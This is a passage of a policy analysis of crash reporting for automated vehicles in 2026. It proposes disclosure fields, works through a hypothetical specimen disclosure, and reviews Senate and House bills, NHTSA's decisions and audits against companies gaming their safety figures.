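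A crash rate from supervised testing can be too high or too low as an estimate of the rate without a driver. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often per mile as human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars then had a lower rate than the supervised cars, and Cruise's had a significantly higher one. The supervised rate combines several companies and the driverless samples were small, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether a company's supervised rate predicts its driverless rate.

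Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, published the structure of its safety case, then kept an observer on board its first generation of driverless trucks. In July 2026 it launched a second generation that can run without one, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing whether to allow operation without observers. Any miles on which an observer could take control count as supervised in the formula.

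Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even if none of those miles had involved an injury, Aurora would need about nine times as many, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, to show that its trucks were no worse than average US driving. Their benchmark isn't specific to trucks, whose crashes tend to be more severe. Aurora has agreed to supply 500 trucks to the carrier Hirschbach. If each drove 100,000 miles a year, together they would cover another 440,000 miles about every three days, so the pace of the rollout matters more than the record so far.

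Kodiak, another developer of self-driving trucks, measures its readiness by how much of its safety case it has finished. The figure was 93% in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). This percentage is useful for tracking progress but doesn't measure the probability that the trucks are safe, and the unfinished 7% could contain the hardest questions.

Before Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis in January 2026, it had published collision rates for supervised FSD but no estimate of how many crashes drivers or monitors had prevented. The robotaxis' reported crash rate was 17.5 per million miles with monitors and about 12 afterwards. If nothing else had changed, these counts would be compatible with the monitors having prevented at most about a quarter of reportable crashes. A share that low is plausible because many reportable crashes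 are minor and a monitor can do little about a car approaching from behind. However, the software and streets probably did change, and the counts provide almost no evidence about severe crashes.

Outsiders have had trouble establishing which miles were driverless. As late as August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could report only that the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision. Tesla has since launched a service with its purpose-built Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months. The crash rate would be 40 per million miles if the Cybercabs had driven 200,000 miles in that time, and 4 per million if they had driven 2 million.

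## What a fair crash disclosure would contain

A fair crash disclosure would let readers recalculate a company's main safety claim and see how it changes under other reasonable methods. Many disputes about crash rates persist because the company has information that readers lack, such as how many miles were driverless or how long before a crash the driver took over. Publishing this information would let critics and companies argue from the same crash and mileage data, though it wouldn't settle how safe a system is.

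### The fields

The last three rows apply only to supervised systems.

| Field | What the company publishes | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | A cumulative count at each severity, and a list of all contacts | To see which crashes the main figure leaves out |
| Miles | Miles by county, road type, major software version and type of supervision | To separate easy or supervised driving from the rest |
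| Engagement | For each crash, the seconds from the end of automation to the impact, up to 30 | To apply a 5-second or a 30-second window |
| Human baseline | The human rate for the same outcome, roads and places, with and without each correction | To see how much of the advantage comes from the corrections |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for every rate and comparison | To recognise results that chance could explain |
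| Narratives | A full account of each crash | To check how the company classified it |
| Stoppages | Cases in which a car blocked traffic or emergency crews, with their duration | To find failures that cause no crash |
| Changes of method | Results under the old and new methods for the same period | To tell a new definition from a real improvement |
| System off | Crashes and miles of the same cars driven manually, by road type | To compare similar drivers and cars |
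| Takeovers | Their number, and the sum of their simulated collision probabilities at each severity | To estimate how many crashes drivers prevented |
| Harmful takeovers | Crashes that the system would have avoided if the driver hadn't stepped in | To avoid blaming the system for them |

Companies should break down crashes and miles in the same way. Mileage by software version is little use if readers can't tell which version each crashed car was running.

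A crash disclosure should state whether the car was supervised by nobody, a trained operator or a customer, and should list remote driving separately. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA for part of this in its comments on renewing the federal reporting programme. It wants the form to record the automation level in use immediately before impact, and to distinguish a remote employee who drives the car from one who only gives it guidance.

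### A specimen page

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in one county and sells cars with a Level 2 version of the same software. Its disclosure for one year begins with the robotaxis, which drove 10 million miles on ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel. Rates are per million miles, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Crashes | Rate | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
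| Death | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.4) | 0.02 | Too few miles |
| Serious injury or worse | 1 | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.6) | 0.20 | −50% (−99% to +179%) |
| Any injury or worse | 9 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.7) | 3.00 | −70% (−86% to −43%) |
| The same, without correcting for unreported crashes | 9 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.7) | 2.04 | −56% (−80% to −16%) |
| Any contact | 84 | 8.4 (6.7 to 10.4) | None available | – |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 5 | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.2) | 1.50 | −67% (−89% to −22%) |

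The robotaxis also drove 2 million miles on freeways and had one injury crash there.

The second table covers customers' cars, which drove 40 million miles with the system on. It counts crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

| | Freeways | Other roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 24 million | 16 million | 40 million |
| Crashes, system on within 30 seconds of impact | 6 | 14 | 20 |
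| Crashes, system on within 5 seconds of impact | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Crashes expected at the same cars' rates with the system off | 9.6 | 20.0 | 29.6 |
| Takeovers | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Sum of simulated crash probabilities | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Crashes that takeovers caused | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated crashes with no driver | 14 | 38 | 52 |

The company adds these notes:

- Version 8 of the robotaxi software drove 6 million of the street miles and had 3 injury crashes. Version 9 drove 4 million and had 6.
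- Robotaxis blocked a lane for more than two minutes 31 times. Four of these stops delayed an emergency vehicle, one of them by 22 minutes.
- The estimate of 52 crashes falls to 36 if other road users react quickly in the simulations, and rises to 73 if they react slowly.
- Since January the robotaxi counts have included crashes in which a remote employee was driving. The old method would have given 83 contacts instead of 84.
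- Unredacted narratives of all crashes are attached.

A regulator would probably notice the software versions first. Version 9 had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, three times version 8's rate. If the two were equally safe, there would be about a one in ten chance of version 9 having at least six of the nine crashes. That isn't enough evidence for a recall, but it is a good reason to read version 9's six crash narratives this week. The regulator would also ask about the delayed emergency vehicles, which don't appear in either table.

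If the company wanted to let the customers' cars drive unsupervised, the regulator should refuse. Without a driver the system would have had an estimated 52 airbag crashes, compared with about 30 for people driving the same cars on the same kinds of road. Even the most favourable simulation gives 36.

A buyer would learn that drivers using the system had 32% fewer airbag crashes than expected, with an interval from 59% fewer to 4% more. With a 5-second window, the company could advertise a statistically significant 46% reduction. The buyer would also learn that drivers had prevented about two-thirds of the crashes the system would otherwise have had. That is one prevented crash per 1.2 million miles, which is too rare for most owners to notice.

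A researcher would see that the robotaxis still have an injury advantage over human drivers without the correction for unreported crashes, but a smaller one. The researcher could conclude almost nothing from the serious-injury row. The 84 contacts have no human baseline, but the researcher could still look for patterns in them, and would also ask whether customers turn the driver-assistance system off in rain or heavy traffic.

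### Proposals in Washington

In their June letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. They also want companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim (Office of Senator Markey). That last request is the most useful against misleading advertising, because a company could still choose an unusual measure but would have to show how it calculated the result.

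Senator Markey had already introduced a bill with more exact requirements, the *AV Safety Data Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require monthly mileage reports, broken down by model, major software version, county, road type (freeway or not) and whether anyone was in the car. NHTSA would have to publish the reports in machine-readable form and couldn't weaken the requirements for ten years. According to Markey's office (2026), Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a House version in July 2025.

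The Senate bill has two gaps that a small amendment could fix. The mileage data wouldn't separate supervised from driverless operation, because a test car with a safety operator and a robotaxi with a passenger both have an occupant. For Level 2 cars, companies could submit monthly data only from driving with the system engaged. This protects drivers' privacy but leaves out manual miles in the same cars, the best available baseline.

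The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as Representative Latta introduced it in February, would require much less. ADS manufacturers would report their total mileage each quarter for five years, with miles in paid service shown separately. They would report only the kinds of crash that now must be reported within five days. The federal order would no longer apply to ADS vehicles, so NHTSA would stop receiving monthly reports of their minor crashes.

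Under the House bill, companies would have to report a crash within 30 days of it or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. An earlier draft allowed 20 days and 7 days, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. In testimony to a House committee, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft let manufacturers hide crash details and left out takeovers and other events without a crash. Representative Bilirakis has offered a replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), so the final terms may differ.

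The comments NHTSA received in spring 2026 were often more practical. IIHS had to discard 25% of the separate incidents it examined because they weren't on public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes. It asked for one up-to-date record per crash, KABCO injury grades and specific descriptions of damage, since "minor damage" had been used for both a scratched bumper and a broken rear windscreen. It also suggested a shorter form for minor crashes.

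The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) asked for monthly mileage and operating hours, but only from commercial ADS operators. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* focused on secrecy and on crashes that manufacturers don't hear about. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) wanted reports when cars disrupt traffic or emergency services. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, wanted to end Level 2 reporting.

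In the next table, a dash means that the proposal contains no specific request on the subject.

| Proposal | Mileage | Level 2 | Events without a crash | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Blumenthal's letter | Yes | Included | Yes | Criticises Tesla's redactions |
| Senate bill | Monthly and detailed | Included, system on only | Unplanned stoppages | Publish all reports |
| House bill | Quarterly totals for five years | Excluded | – | Keep existing protections |
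| IIHS | Monthly, by location | – | – | No redaction of whole narratives |
| Virginia | Monthly, by state or smaller area | No mileage duty | – | Full reports for states |
| Texas | – | – | Disruptions | Reconsider secrecy about operating conditions |
| Consumer Reports | – | Keep | – | Narratives rarely secret |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | – | End reporting | – | – |

None of these proposals calls for companies to simulate what would have happened if a human hadn't taken over. Even if Congress passed the Senate bill unchanged, readers couldn't estimate how a supervised system would perform without supervision.

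The Alliance complains that the federal data lack context because nobody adjusts them for the number of vehicles or miles. The criticism is fair, but the Alliance doesn't ask for mileage reports, which would be the obvious remedy. It says it would support a national data repository for ADS vehicles if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting requirements.

### NHTSA's reasons for declining

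NHTSA rejected the main proposals in May 2026. It declined to collect mileage because the order exists to find defects and the extra data would add to its burden.

Virginia replies that a system with ten crashes may be safer than one with two if it drives much farther. Mileage also helps in finding defects. Suppose a company's crashes rise from 10 to 20 in a quarter. If its mileage also doubled, there may be nothing to investigate, but if its mileage stayed the same, something may have gone wrong. NHTSA now has to ask the company for its mileage to tell which is the case.

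NHTSA's objection to mileage reports is weak for ADS companies, because the extra cost looks small. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and costs $252.58. If a mileage report took as long, monthly reports from the 67 ADS companies it expects to file would cost about $203,000 a year. They would take 1,608 hours, adding 8% to the programme's total hours. Some companies would also have to pay to set up the reports, but Virginia notes that commercial operators already track their mileage.

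The objection is stronger for Level 2 cars, because manufacturers may have little contact with a car after selling it. Even so, MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, was able to study driver-assistance features by pooling mileage that several carmakers had collected through data links and at dealer visits. But an odometer reading at a dealer doesn't separate out the miles driven with a system switched on. NHTSA could begin with manufacturers that already record those miles, particularly those that cite them in advertising.

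NHTSA also refused to require reports of near-misses and successful interventions by automated systems, because of the burden. The burden would be large if each event needed a full report. The 100-Car study of human drivers recorded about 11 near-crashes for every crash. At that ratio, ADS companies would file nearly 60,000 near-miss reports a year, taking about 119,000 hours, or six times the present programme's total. An automated monthly count would take far less work, but it would need an agreed definition of what to count, and there isn't one.

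*Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026) suggests giving systems credit for each crash they avoid. Marsh runs Robo Shepherd, a company that commented on the programme. Counting successful interventions this way would also give more credit to a system that often gets into dangerous situations and narrowly escapes than to one that stays out of them.

NHTSA said that independent verification would delay reports and make them more burdensome. That is a good reason not to verify a crash before the five-day deadline, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample six months later, when the police report is available and the early warning has served its purpose.

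Some commenters think the existing burden is higher than NHTSA estimates. Texas warned that two hours may be too little for small companies. The Alliance pointed out that manufacturers have to review every crash they hear about, including those that turn out not to be reportable. Under a separate programme, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. If reviewing each took half an hour, the crash-reporting programme would need another 9,000 hours a year, and its cost would rise from about $2.4 million to $3.6 million. That is still only about $32,000 per company on average, though costs vary widely between companies.

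The Alliance also wants to replace the 30-second window with the 5 seconds that UN Regulation No. 171 uses for safety-critical occurrences. NHTSA kept 30 seconds, partly because changing it would make reports harder to compare over time. Recording how many seconds before each crash the system was last engaged, for every crash within the 30-second window, would satisfy both. Researchers could apply the 5-second window without losing the crashes that happen after a late or clumsy takeover.

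### Blocked ambulances and other events without a crash

In July 2026, two months after NHTSA declined to add new types of incident, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. According to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026), the cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

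A reporting rule should cover blocked ambulances as well as crashes, since a patient can die from a delay of a few minutes without anyone recording a collision. NHTSA found this pattern without such a rule, but that same month it made the case for requiring crash reports. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to learn of automated-vehicle crashes "in an ad hoc manner", through journalists, police referrals and voluntary reports, and that the order made this information timely and consistent.

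The Senate bill has a workable starting definition of an "unplanned stoppage event": a car stops in a travel lane and can't continue without help, or interferes with public transport, emergency crews or roadworks. Companies would report when and where it happened, how it ended, and how many seconds they took to intervene.

The definition of a stoppage is too broad to require a full report on every event. It would include a robotaxi that stops for an empty bag and waits ten seconds for a remote assistant to approve its path. Companies could count short stops automatically and write reports only for those that last more than two minutes or affect an emergency vehicle. Driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't a stoppage, so it needs a separate category for traffic violations, which Markey and Blumenthal's letter includes.

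Mullin has also introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Regulators would need counts of blocked emergency vehicles to tell whether such standards worked.

### What companies may keep secret

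Some information deserves protection, such as simulator code and sensor designs, which a competitor could use, or an exact time and place, which might identify an injured person. An account of what happened in a crash on a public road deserves less. Consumer Reports argues that it should carry a "heavy presumption of transparency", and police reports often contain much of it already.

Virginia found that fields in crash reports are often filled in with "other (see narrative)", so redacting the narrative can make several other answers useless. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026) asked NHTSA to add a field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and NHTSA replied that the form already has one. But companies can ask to keep the answer confidential, and Texas suggested that NHTSA reconsider allowing this when a car was outside its domain.

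A reasonable compromise would be to publish the narrative, software version, road and month, and to give states the exact date and coordinates under privacy restrictions. IIHS points out that other crash databases already include road names. Giving states full access might require legislation because of federal confidentiality rules. The House bill would give states a way to get crash information while keeping it confidential. NHTSA could make more narratives public on its own, because its chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims.

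### Gaming and audit

Any published measure gives a company a reason to improve the number without improving the car. The table lists some ways to do this and a safeguard against each.

| What a company could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Tell supervisors to take over earlier | Add simulated collision probabilities to the crash count |
| End automation just before an impact | Publish the seconds between the two |
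| Count only "at-fault" or "notable" crashes | Define severity by outcome and list every contact |
| Assume that other drivers react quickly | Repeat the simulations with a shared reference model |
| Choose a high human baseline | Use one from an independent body |
| Avoid collecting data about severe crashes | Match reports against police records |
| End the reporting period before a bad month | Report on fixed dates |

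Early takeovers are the hardest to correct for, because a short simulation of what would have happened without the takeover can end before the car reaches the difficult junction. The company should therefore publish where operators take over and how far they drive before switching the system back on. A map of this data would show whether the system itself ever drives through the worst junctions.

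It is safer to count all crashes with a given outcome and let readers sort them by cause than to use a narrower definition. Marsh proposed counting only incidents that the system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated, and excluding stationary cars that others hit. This would remove many crashes that no software could avoid, but someone would have to decide which crashes those were, and that would usually be the company.

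Auditors can partly test a simulator by running it on close encounters in which nobody took over, where the outcome is known, and adding up the predicted crash probabilities. If the total is 10 and 20 crashes happened, the simulator almost certainly underestimates crash risk. The test is imperfect because drivers may have left the system in control precisely when the danger was lower than it looked. Auditors should also rerun a random sample of takeovers with their own assumptions, which they could do without publishing the company's code.

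Checking for missing crashes is easier. If a company omits one in ten of its reportable crashes, a random sample of 30 police reports of such crashes has a 96% chance of including at least one that the company omitted. State officials could do this check with their own records, but Virginia says the public files lack the exact dates and locations needed to match them. Auditors should also check mileage against odometers, because overstating it by 20% lowers every crash rate by 17%.

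Companies miss some crashes because they aren't looking for them. Ford learned about a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. According to Consumer Reports, Ford was receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that can monitor their cars to be required to identify crashes too. This would reveal crashes that an audit of submitted reports can't find.

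PrimeVitasAI (2026) proposed third-party verification and tamper-evident logs of every decision an AI system makes while controlling a car. NHTSA considered such design requirements outside the scope of crash reporting. The logs could show whether someone had altered a record after a crash, but not whether a baseline was fair or a simulator's results were too optimistic. For most of the problems in the table, a sample audit would be cheaper and more useful.

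### What regulators could require now

NHTSA could require driverless operators to report crash counts, engagement times and mileage without new research. The Senate bill's categories for roads, counties and software versions are clear enough if NHTSA adds the type of supervision. Full narratives and results under both old and new methods also need no technical standard. NHTSA would have to settle only a few details for reporting stoppages, such as the minimum duration.

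Human baselines need more preparation. NHTSA or an independent institute could publish one table of human crash rates by county, road type and severity, with and without corrections, and update it every year. Until then, companies can use their own baselines if they publish the calculation.

Regulators need a standard for simulating takeovers before they make the simulations compulsory. The standard would have to specify which takeovers to simulate, for how long, with which software version and with which models of human reactions. If NHTSA demanded a single number from these simulations today, the company with the most lenient simulator would look safest. NHTSA could instead require companies to keep recordings of their takeovers now, so that auditors can apply a standard to them later. NHTSA's planned rule on ADS performance would be a good place to set that standard.

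NHTSA can already ask some companies to report more. In July 2026 it granted Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without human controls in each of the next two years, with additional reporting requirements, according to Carrier Management (2026). An oversight condition lets NHTSA issue new operating terms as the technology develops, and the agency could use those terms to test mileage and stoppage reports on a small fleet. This approach can't cover the whole industry because cars with ordinary controls don't need the exemption.

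The House bill would also generally stop states from requiring their own reports of the crashes it covers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in a July letter for national data-sharing, but also for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. If federal rules replace the states' own reporting, information that NHTSA doesn't ask for may not reach any regulator.
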